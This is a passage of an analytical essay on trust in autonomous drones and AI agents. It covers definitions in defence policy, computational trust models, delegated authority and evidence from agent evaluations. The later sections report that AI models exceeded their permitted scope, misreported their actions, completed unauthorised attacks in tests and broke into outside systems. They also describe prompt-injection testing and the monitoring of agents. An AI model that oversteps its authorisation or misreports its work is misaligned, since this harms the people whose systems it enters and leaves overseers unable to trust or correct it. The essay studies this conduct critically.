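The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the memorandum to 5 June 2026, which put the deadline at 3 September, and notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending and urged the department to use it to tighten its definitions.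 No new version was publicly known by the start of December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

The memorandum's definitions suggest what a new version might require. It defines reliability as performing as required "under given conditions", which tests and proofs can support, and robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. Robustness is much harder to show because an assurance case usually covers only the intended conditions. For example, a monitor can land the drone safely in a gale that nobody planned for, but it can't make the drone finish the inspection.

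The same memorandum calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter that June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire. His concern is reasonable, but a short deadline for rewriting the policy need not mean less testing of each weapon, which will depend on whether the new version keeps the two reviews.

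The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Four of the ten officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system after deployment. The principles come from a 2021 memo and are not binding. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the survey doesn't show how many fall under Directive 3000.09.

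Monitoring is still the most worrying problem. The drone's assurance case relied on a battery gauge that the engineers had tested only in warm conditions. The first winter's landing records would reveal the error, but only if someone read them. The Pentagon office that helps teach staff the responsible-AI principles received permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026.

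## Trust between machines, and machines' trust in people

Assurance cases and run-time monitors help people decide whether to trust a drone. But a drone that can accept or refuse tasks also needs some way to assess whoever assigns them. Suppose the drone receives a message to break off its inspection and land in a field two kilometres away. The operator may have sent it because a helicopter is approaching, or she may have typed the wrong coordinates. The message may also have come from a thief who is waiting in the field to take the drone.

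Abbass and colleagues split such an exchange into two relationships and recommend modelling each separately. The operator trusts the drone with the task, and the drone, if it accepts, trusts her with its time and effort. The drone therefore has to consider whether the task is a trick to keep it busy or weaken it. In their 2018 volume, they add that researchers working out how a machine can assess trust should study machines, not only copy what people do.

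The battery charge and flying hours at stake belong to the company, so a drone that checks its orders is protecting its owner and the people below. But Abbass and colleagues recount Camp's point that a very secure system may demand so much proof of identity that its users find it unreliable. If the drone rejects one genuine order in 50, an operator who sends 100 orders a day will have about two rejected, and one of them could be the warning about the helicopter.

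### Giving trust a number

Marsh (1994), in *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept*, set out to build trust into software agents so that they could decide when to cooperate. He gave trust a value from −1, for complete distrust, up to but not including +1. He left out +1 because he thought that trusting someone involves weighing evidence about them, and blind trust does not. (Nguyen's account of trust as an unquestioning attitude implies nearly the opposite.)

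Marsh separated three kinds of trust. Basic trust is an agent's overall disposition to trust, which comes from all its experience. General trust is its trust in one particular agent, and situational trust is its trust in that agent in one particular situation. A drone might have general trust of 0.6 in another drone, but situational trust of only 0.2 in its wind reports from a narrow valley. The agent cooperates if its situational trust is above a threshold, which depends on the risk, the importance of the situation and the other agent's competence.

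The scale is weakest at zero. Marsh acknowledges that an agent may assign zero because it has never met the other agent, or because a once-trusted agent has behaved badly. These cases call for different responses, since a stranger may be worth trying out on something unimportant. Marsh also says his values represent subjective probabilities, which can't be negative. If −1 stands for a probability of 0 and +1 for a probability of 1, then zero becomes 50%, and a stranger gets the same value as a drone that is wrong half the time.

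### Opinions that include uncertainty

Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, introduced a method called subjective logic that keeps ignorance separate. It describes an "opinion" by three numbers that add up to 1. After *r* good experiences and *s* bad ones, they are:

belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

Suppose drone A uses wind reports from drone B, which is further along the power line. When A reaches the place B reported on, it measures the wind itself and counts B's report as good if the two figures are within 2 metres per second of each other.

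| B's record | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability that the next report is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 good, 2 bad | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| 80 good, 20 bad | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| 50 good, 50 bad | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The top and bottom rows have the same probability but different uncertainty, because A has no information about one drone and a great deal about the other.

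*Subjective Logic* (Jøsang, 2016) gets the last column by multiplying the uncertainty by a base rate, the probability before any evidence, and adding the result to the belief. The table uses a base rate of 0.5, so the arithmetic is the same as in the running count that researchers use to model operators' trust. If A knows that 90% of reports from this type of drone are good, the base rate is 0.9, and the probability for 8 good reports and 2 bad ones rises from 0.75 to 0.82.

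### Second-hand opinions

Drone A may also need to assess drone C, which it has never met. B has checked ten of C's reports, and its opinion of C is 0.67 belief, 0.17 disbelief and 0.17 uncertainty. In the standard rule, A multiplies B's belief and disbelief by its own belief in B's advice, and treats the rest as uncertainty. If A's belief in B's advice is also 0.67, A's opinion of C is 0.44, 0.11 and 0.44. If the opinion passes through one more drone that A trusts equally, the figures become 0.30, 0.07 and 0.63.

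Under this rule, distrust of B makes A less certain about C but never leads A to believe the opposite of what B reports. This is appropriate if B is careless, but it wastes information if B is always wrong. A also needs a record of B's advice about other drones, because a drone with an excellent wind sensor may still be bad at assessing its neighbours.

Researchers disagree on how to discount such opinions. HandWiki's *Evidence-based Subjective Logic* (2022) describes a variant that gives less weight to the evidence behind an opinion. If A counts each of B's ten experiences as two thirds of an experience, A's opinion of C is 0.62 belief, 0.15 disbelief and 0.23 uncertainty. That is about half the uncertainty that the standard rule gives for the same advice, so designers need a reason for the rule they choose.

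When several drones advise A, it needs to track where each got its information. Huhns and Buell pointed out in *Trusted Autonomy* that independent confirmation makes a claim more credible, while repetition of a single source does not. If B and D have each checked ten different reports from C, A can draw on twenty checked reports, but it has only ten if D is just passing on B's results.

### Reputation and how to cheat it

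An agent can learn little about a stranger from Huhns and Buell's ingredients of trust, such as an explicit ethics, and their own research was on reputation. *Trust Representation and Aggregation in a Distributed Agent System* describes the best-known reputation system, eBay's. Buyers and sellers rate each other, and a person's reputation is the sum of the ratings from the last six months. The paper criticizes such central systems for having a single point of failure.

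Adding up ratings also favors sellers who have more of them. If a good rating adds one point and a bad rating subtracts one, a seller with 1,000 good ratings and 100 bad ones scores 900 and ranks above a seller with 800 good ratings and no bad ones. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) handles this better because it uses the counts to estimate the probability that a seller's next rating will be good, which is 0.91 for the first seller and 0.999 for the second.

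Both methods assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the ratings. This is reasonable for drones that belong to one company, but it may not be if several firms sell wind reports to each other's drones.

A firm with a bad record can start again under a new name. After 2 good reports and 18 bad ones, its estimated probability of performing well is 0.14, and a new identity raises this to 0.50. Huhns and Buell thought that agents had to persist for trust to develop, but this firm can discard its identity. Buyers can remove the advantage by giving every newcomer a low base rate, but then honest newcomers will struggle to find customers. Making a new identity expensive is usually better, for example through a registration fee or a certificate tied to the aircraft. Credentials might do the same for AI agents.

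Firms can also collude. If three friends of the bad firm each claim to have received 30 good reports from it, its probability rises from 0.14 to 0.83. Discounting is a good defence at first, because a buyer with no experience of the three friends has no belief in their advice, so their praise adds only uncertainty. But the friends can earn belief by giving honest advice about everyone else. Buyers therefore also need proof that the rated transactions took place, and may want to treat firms that mostly praise one another as a single source.

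The hardest case to prevent is a firm that behaves well until it can gain more from a lie than from its reputation. After 98 good reports, the estimated probability that its next report will be good is 0.99. If it then reports calm air where there is a gale and a rival's drone crashes, the estimate falls only to 0.98. Buyers can make the estimate respond faster by reducing the weight of all earlier reports by 10% whenever a new one arrives. A long, perfect record then counts as only ten good reports, and the lie lowers the estimate from 0.92 to 0.83. However, uncertainty never falls below 0.17 under this method, even for an honest firm.

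Forgetting old evidence only limits the damage after the lie. A buyer can protect itself beforehand by refusing to risk an aircraft on a single purchased report. It can also keep a separate record for each kind of situation, as Marsh's situational trust suggests, because 98 accurate reports of calm air are poor evidence of honesty about gales.

### Vehicles that meet once

Trust based on reputation requires a history, which two driverless cars that share a junction for ten seconds may not have. In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025) instead have vehicles assess one another by how well placed they are to see something. In their example, five vehicles at a junction must determine whether a pedestrian is on the crossing. The method ranks them by how much of the crossing each camera covers and how large the pedestrian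 appears in its image. One vehicle trusts another only if the other is at least as good on both measures.

Under the "two-expert" rule, a vehicle changes its conclusion only if two better-placed vehicles contradict it. In the example, two of the five vehicles wrongly report that the crossing is free, and the rule corrects both.

Saidi and colleagues then simulated 20 systems with random qualities and beliefs, in up to 100 configurations. Before the systems shared information, 52.7% of their beliefs were wrong.

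| Rule | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the single best-placed system | 50.4% | 3% |
| Follow the best two if they agree | 50.8% | 2% |
| Follow the majority | 8% | 50% |

The figures for the majority rule need caution because they must be percentages of different totals. Only 47.3% of beliefs were right to begin with, so the rule can't have turned 50% of all beliefs from right to wrong. The order of the rules is clearer than the size of the differences between them.

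The simulation also favours the experts because it assumes that systems with better qualities make fewer errors. A vehicle with an excellent view and a faulty classifier would rank near the top and mislead the rest. Majority rule did badly in a group whose members were wrong more often than right. But if five vehicles are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. Saidi and colleagues recognise that majority rule depends on the quality of the group.

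Counting errors also gives a missed pedestrian and a falsely reported one equal weight, although the first can lead to a death and the second to a needless stop. Huhns and Buell observed that cautious systems often need several indicators to grant trust but only one to withdraw it. Similarly, a car could require two well-placed vehicles to agree that the crossing is clear, but slow down if any credible vehicle reports a pedestrian.

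### When a machine assesses a person

Before a drone hands control to its operator, its software should have some evidence that she is ready. Abbass and colleagues report that people's performance degrades rapidly when automation does the whole task and they only watch for failures. "Adaptive automation" is meant to address this by giving the operator small manual tasks from time to time. The system can shift work to her when a critical event occurs, on a schedule based on a model of how people perform, or in response to continuous measurements of her performance and physiological state. Parasuraman and colleagues argued for combining these three methods.

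A handover depends on how the operator compares with the drone at that moment. Suppose the drone completes 55% of flights in gusts. The operator completes 80% if she has been paying attention and 30% if she has lost track of the flight. If *q* is the probability that she has been paying attention, the drone should hand over when

0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.55, which means q > 0.5.

After a long, uneventful flight, the software puts *q* at 0.4, so it should keep control unless it can learn more. It asks her which way the wind is pushing the aircraft. If attentive operators answer correctly 90% of the time and inattentive ones 30%, a correct answer raises *q* to 0.67 and a wrong one lowers it to 0.09. An "OK" button would be much less useful, because if 90% of attentive operators and 85% of inattentive ones press it, a press raises *q* only to 0.41, and the software should still keep control.

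These figures are invented, and designers would have to measure the real ones for their own operators. The experiments on trust-aware robots are only partly relevant, because Chen and colleagues' robot arm estimated how much its partner trusted it, not how attentive or skilled she was.

A machine can sometimes act safely without assessing the person. The F-16's ground collision avoidance system doesn't need to detect whether the pilot is conscious, because it can perform a safe manoeuvre on its own. But a drone that has no good options left and needs its operator's help must assess whether she can give it.

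A low rating can also be hard for the operator to change, although Abbass and colleagues contend that machines get over doubts faster than people, who tend to interpret later events as confirming them. If the software rates the operator as a poor pilot and stops handing her the controls, it collects no evidence that could change the rating, and she loses practice. The company should therefore let her see her rating and give her a way to challenge it, such as a supervised flight.

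### Whether this is only reliability estimation

One could object that none of this is trust, because drone A counts B's errors and estimates how often B will be right, as an engineer would with any sensor. Marsh's description of his trust values as subjective probabilities supports the objection, as does the arithmetic of subjective logic. The objection seems correct for wind reports within one company's fleet, where engineers could call the result a reliability estimate without losing any meaning.

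The objection is weaker when the other machine's owner has something to gain. Rating a faulty sensor doesn't make it more accurate, but a firm that sells reports may behave better to protect its rating. Jøsang and Ismail say reputation systems can "foster good behaviour", and give this as one of their purposes. The estimate then affects the behaviour it is meant to predict, and the buyer's situation is closer to the trust game than to a test of equipment.

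Trust can also depend on the pattern of errors. Suppose two drones have each sent 8 good reports and 2 bad ones. The first drone's errors came at random, while the second's both came when a competitor was about to fly into a gale. Subjective logic produces the same opinion of both drones if it uses only the counts. A buyer who asks who gained from the errors would keep using the first drone for minor decisions and stop dealing with the second drone's owner.

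## Authority delegated to AI agents

Suppose the drone has photographed a cracked insulator, and the operator tells an AI agent, "Get the insulator on pylon 47 replaced by Friday, and don't spend more than $2,000." The agent is a program built around a language model, so it takes instructions in ordinary language. It can read the maintenance records, send email from the operator's account, book a repair crew and order parts.

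Behind the ridge, the drone had to choose between flying on, hovering and turning back. The agent can do almost anything a clerk with the same passwords could do, including things the operator never thought of, such as cancelling another crew's job to free that crew for Friday. The agent also has no fixed operating conditions. The company could limit the drone to winds of 12 metres per second, but there is no similar figure for when "get it replaced" becomes too difficult for the agent, so its assurance case would have no clear boundary.

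The agent also has to work out part of the task for itself. A cheap insulator might arrive on Thursday and a better one on Monday, and the instruction leaves open whether the deadline matters more than quality. Benk and Sokol distinguish between making a choice, selecting a strategy for making it, and deciding which goals and options count. The operator delegated mostly choices to the drone, but she has delegated some of all three to the agent.

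### What the agent may do, can do and will do

The scope of a delegation is the set of actions, resources and purposes that it authorises. For example, an agent might be authorised to order a part and book a crew, using resources that include $2,000, for the purpose of replacing one insulator. Spending $300 on garden chairs would then be outside the agent's scope, even if the purchasing account accepted the order.

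An operator needs to know whether an agent may do something, whether it can, and whether it will stay within what it was asked to do. Permissions set what the agent may do, and trial tasks give evidence of what it can do. To find out whether it will stay within the request, someone has to observe it when a forbidden step would help it finish. For example, an agent with a valid login and great skill at scheduling could use both to cancel another crew's job.

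*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats an agent's autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from its capability. For example, a company can limit an agent's authority to drafting emails even if the agent is capable of negotiating a contract.

### Delegation that others can check

The operator could paste a company card number into her instructions and tell the agent to stay under $2,000. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) discuss a similar arrangement for buying a flight and object that the spending limit depends on the agent behaving reliably. They propose authenticated delegation, which lets a third party, such as a parts supplier, verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has permitted the action.

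One design for delegating authority to AI agents extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the protocols that already let people give a calendar app access to their airline bookings. One digital token identifies the user and another identifies the agent. A delegation token, which the user signs, links the two and can state what the agent may do, when the permission expires and where to check whether the user has revoked it.

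South and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that makes appointments and payments on the web. For the insulator, the process might go like this:

1. Software translates the operator's instruction into a precise policy. The agent may read the records for pylon 47, email the repair crew, order from three named suppliers and spend $2,000 in total, until 6 pm on Friday.
2. She reads the policy, removes a supplier whose contract has ended, and signs.
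3. The agent sends a supplier an order for $1,400, along with the delegation token.
4. The supplier checks the signature, the expiry time, the limits and whether she has revoked the token, then accepts the order.
5. The agent tries to add express delivery for $900. This would bring the total to $2,300, so the payment system refuses.
6. The log records the order and the refusal under the agent's identity, and an auditor can trace both to the operator's signature.

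The spending limit needs a shared record. If the agent ordered $1,400 of parts from each of two suppliers at the same moment, each supplier would see an order below the $2,000 limit, although the total would be $2,800. *Provable Authority* (2026) deals with this by reserving the money against the overall limit before issuing a single-use credential. It also describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user signs a mandate tied to the contents of a transaction and gets a receipt.

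Revoking an agent's permission also has limits, because it only prevents later actions. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets an agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times, and can withdraw the permission early if the agent misbehaves. If the agent can spend the full $50,000 in a second, the right to revoke gives her very little protection. If it can spend only $1,000 an hour, and she notices the problem and revokes the permission within three hours, she loses at most $3,000.

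South and colleagues recommend building on limits to resources, such as accounts and files, because ordinary software can enforce them without interpreting language. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) also describes access to resources as easier to constrain than everything an agent might do. I think this is the right place to start, but it leaves a large gap. The policy for the insulator allows the agent to email the repair crew, and doesn't prevent it from falsely telling them that a manager has approved overtime.

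South and colleagues acknowledge that software may misread an ambiguous instruction when translating it into a policy, and that the person reviewing the policy may miss the mistake, especially if the policy is long. The operator, who caught the expired contract in a policy of a few lines, would be less likely to catch it in a policy of three hundred lines.

### When agents delegate to other agents

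The operator's agent may pass part of the job to the repair contractor's scheduling agent. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) propose that an agent should pass on only the permissions the smaller task requires. The contractor's agent would learn which hours are free on Friday but could not see the budget or place orders. *Overlaying Governance* adds that a delegation can limit how many times agents pass authority on, or require several people to approve it.

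If an agent starts to behave suspiciously, Tomašev and colleagues want its permissions to lapse immediately along the whole chain. This could disrupt unrelated work if several customers share an agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes VERA, a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent line of authorisation remains valid. If the insulator job were cancelled, the contractor's agent could still schedule other repairs.

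When the contractor's agent finishes, the operator's agent checks the result and issues a signed receipt that records who did which task, when and to what specification. In a longer chain, each agent checks the work of the one it hired and passes the receipts up. The operator's agent then has to judge how well the contractor's agent does its own work and checks that of other agents.

A receipt shows who vouched for the work but doesn't prove that the work is good. Suppose an agent gets 10% of its jobs wrong. If the checker catches 80% of these mistakes, 2% of jobs go through with an undetected error. If the checker runs on the same language model and tends to make the same mistakes, it might catch only 30%, and the figure rises to 7%. Tomašev and colleagues warn that relying on a few underlying models can make failures happen together.

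Their main remedy is to keep dividing a task until someone can verify the outcome of each piece. This suits programming, where automatic tests can check each part, better than it suits other work. If the crew has to cross a farmer's field, and the agent's job includes keeping him on good terms with the company, dividing that job into ten messages doesn't make the result easier to verify.

Tomašev and colleagues also found gaps in the protocols that agents were using in early 2026. The Model Context Protocol, which connects models to tools, had no built-in way to limit an agent to read-only access. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, accepted a task as complete without further verification. The researchers report no trial of their own proposed framework. They concede that negotiating and verifying a contract can take more effort than a small task is worth, so agents should carry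 out short, low-risk tasks directly.

### How reliability shrinks the task

An operator who sets an agent's permissions still needs to know whether it is good enough for the job. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

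In December 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on the same set of tasks. Asking for 80% reliability instead of 50% therefore makes the longest suitable task about eleven times shorter. METR fits a curve in which the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer. For a task of *t* minutes, the two estimates imply roughly

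chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / 289)^0.585)

| Chance of success required | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The last two rows are extrapolations from the curve, not METR's measurements. By the earlier rule for delegation, an operator needs a 95% chance of success if a failure would do 19 times as much harm as a success would do good. She could then give this model only jobs that would take a person a couple of minutes.

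But the operator can often reduce the harm from failure instead. If tests reveal a faulty program before anyone uses it, the harm from a failed attempt may be only a fifth of the benefit of a success. The threshold for delegating then drops to a 17% chance of success, so it makes sense to let the agent try tasks it will probably fail. Testing can't prevent the harm from an angry email to the farmer once the agent has sent it. How much an operator can delegate therefore depends on whether she can check and undo the work, as well as on the model's ability.

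METR's estimate of the longer horizon is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its tasks mostly involve software, so the results are a poor guide to dealing with farmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that the horizon measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long the model runs. Newer models have longer horizons, and METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

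### What users do

Anthropic's study analysed millions of interactions, many of them with its programming agent, Claude Code. Among people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with automatic approval, so the agent did not ask before each action. Among those with at least 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

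Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. Anthropic described trust as building steadily, but noted that some users may have been changing a default setting that asked them to approve every action.

Anthropic also suggested that people give models less freedom than the models can handle, partly because METR's time horizon was about five hours. That inference is weak because a model with that horizon fails half of all five-hour tasks, so users have good reason to delegate shorter ones.

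The rise in interruptions looks like a sign of calibration, as if experienced users had learned when to step in instead of approving every step. It could also result from the shift to automatic approval, because users who approve each action by hand can reject a bad one and have little need to interrupt. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve by hand and 21% when approval is automatic. If the share of automatic sessions rises from 20% to 40%, interruptions rise from 5% to 9% of turns, even if nobody gets better at noticing mistakes.

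Researchers need to know whether people stop an agent when it is about to do something wrong in order to distinguish calibrated trust from complacency. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which an outside firm had 1,053 paid testers work on programming tasks and replaced one permission request with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier, which Anthropic was about to make the default, blocked 89% of the same commands.

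People and the classifier together would have blocked 89.6%, so human review added almost nothing. This is strong evidence of inattention, although the testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose. It is weaker evidence for the classifier, because Anthropic was promoting its own product and did not report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands. At one customer, about 10% of sessions included a refusal, but some of those refusals may have been mistakes.

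Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run a command but reject 39% of its plans. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove complacency. But people seem to pay more attention to a plan than to the hundredth command. Tomašev and colleagues recommend interrupting people only when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. The agent might ask our operator before ordering a part she can't return, but look up delivery times without asking.

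Outside researchers have also begun to study such data. Anthropic gave groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR a tool to analyse about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The groups chose their own questions but depended on Anthropic for the data and the tool. The company could review their work only for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy.

### Agents that exceed their scope

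In September 2026, OpenAI shelved its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. An agent's own account of its actions may be wrong, so an audit log should come from the services the agent uses.

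The model had also become better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, found it hard to balance persistence against staying in scope. In the insulator job, for example, an agent that gives up as soon as it finds the approved suppliers out of stock is not much use, but a more persistent one may order from a supplier the operator never approved.

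The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* gives the share of runs in which each model completed an attack that nobody had authorised:

| Model | Runs with a completed unauthorised attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (smaller set of tests) | 0% |
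| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

In some tests, Astra took unlisted actions even though its instructions stated that anything not listed was out of scope. Its reasoning sometimes described an action as out of scope, then justified it as harmless or not explicitly forbidden. The attacks harmed nobody, and OpenAI's standard safeguards were off. The institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation.

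These rates depend on both how willing a model is to attempt an attack and how able it is to complete one. If two models both attempted an attack in 30% of runs, and one succeeded in 21% of its attempts and the other in 97%, their completion rates would be about 6% and 29%. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that newer models are more willing to exceed their scope. Either explanation is worrying, since a completed attack does the same damage. The exercises also provide little evidence of how often an agent would overstep while ordering an insulator.

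Some failures happened outside simulations. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI's agents had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Australia's public health insurance system. On 20 September, a different OpenAI model that was supposed to work offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then paused training and tool use for its most capable models.

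The delay between an alert and the response matters as much as the alert itself. The drone's run-time monitor switches control to a fallback within half a second, without waiting for a person. If the response takes two and a half hours, an agent that acts every ten seconds can take 900 actions in the meantime.

Companies continued to give agents more freedom after these events. In late October, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most of its Claude apps. This may well be safer than asking people to approve every action, because the testers caught so few dangerous commands, but it makes users more dependent on the company's classifier.

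### Who vouches for an agent

Most of the evidence about agents comes from the companies that build them. OpenAI's decision to shelve a model shows that a developer can act on bad results, but OpenAI also ran the tests and decided what counted as passing.

Developers also commission outside tests. Anthropic hired the firm Trajectory Labs to test whether hostile text that an agent read while working could make it act against its user. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with the classifier on. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, so if repeated runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, the result rules out only success rates above about 4%. The UK institute is a public body and therefore more independent, but it too tested a model before release, when developers control access.

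In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged the same. Such evaluators could examine incidents that occur during training, which a test of the finished product would miss. Later that month, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for external auditors. An auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own rules could approve a company with weak rules. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight.

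None of these evaluators can vouch for the operator's particular delegation, because they don't know which suppliers her company has approved or what else her email account can access. Her company has to check those details itself.

### Who answers for its acts

South and colleagues look to the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. Under apparent authority, an agent's act can bind a company if an outsider could reasonably believe that the company had authorised it. If the operator's AI agent orders $5,000 of parts, the supplier might argue that the order looked genuine. A delegation token with a $2,000 limit would weaken that argument, because the supplier could have checked the limit. They caution that nobody yet knows how courts will adapt these rules to AI agents.

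One dispute suggests that companies will find it hard to avoid liability for their software. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had given a customer. It lost on the ground that the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure. This reasoning fits Ryan's view that people and firms should answer for what their machines do.

Responsibility is harder to trace when agents hire other agents. Tomašev and colleagues propose that liability should follow the chain of contracts. If the contractor's agent hires a third agent that books the wrong crane, the power company claims against the contractor, and the contractor claims against the third agent's provider. They also propose "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. Software has no money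 of its own, so if an agent accepts liability, its provider or an insurer must pay.

They also warn against putting a person into the chain merely to take the blame. Suppose the operator approves 300 requests a day and one turns out to be disastrous. Her signature is in the log, so the company could say she authorised it. But if about 95% of testers approved an obviously dangerous command after 50 requests, the company should have expected her to miss it, and whoever designed the approval process bears much of the responsibility.
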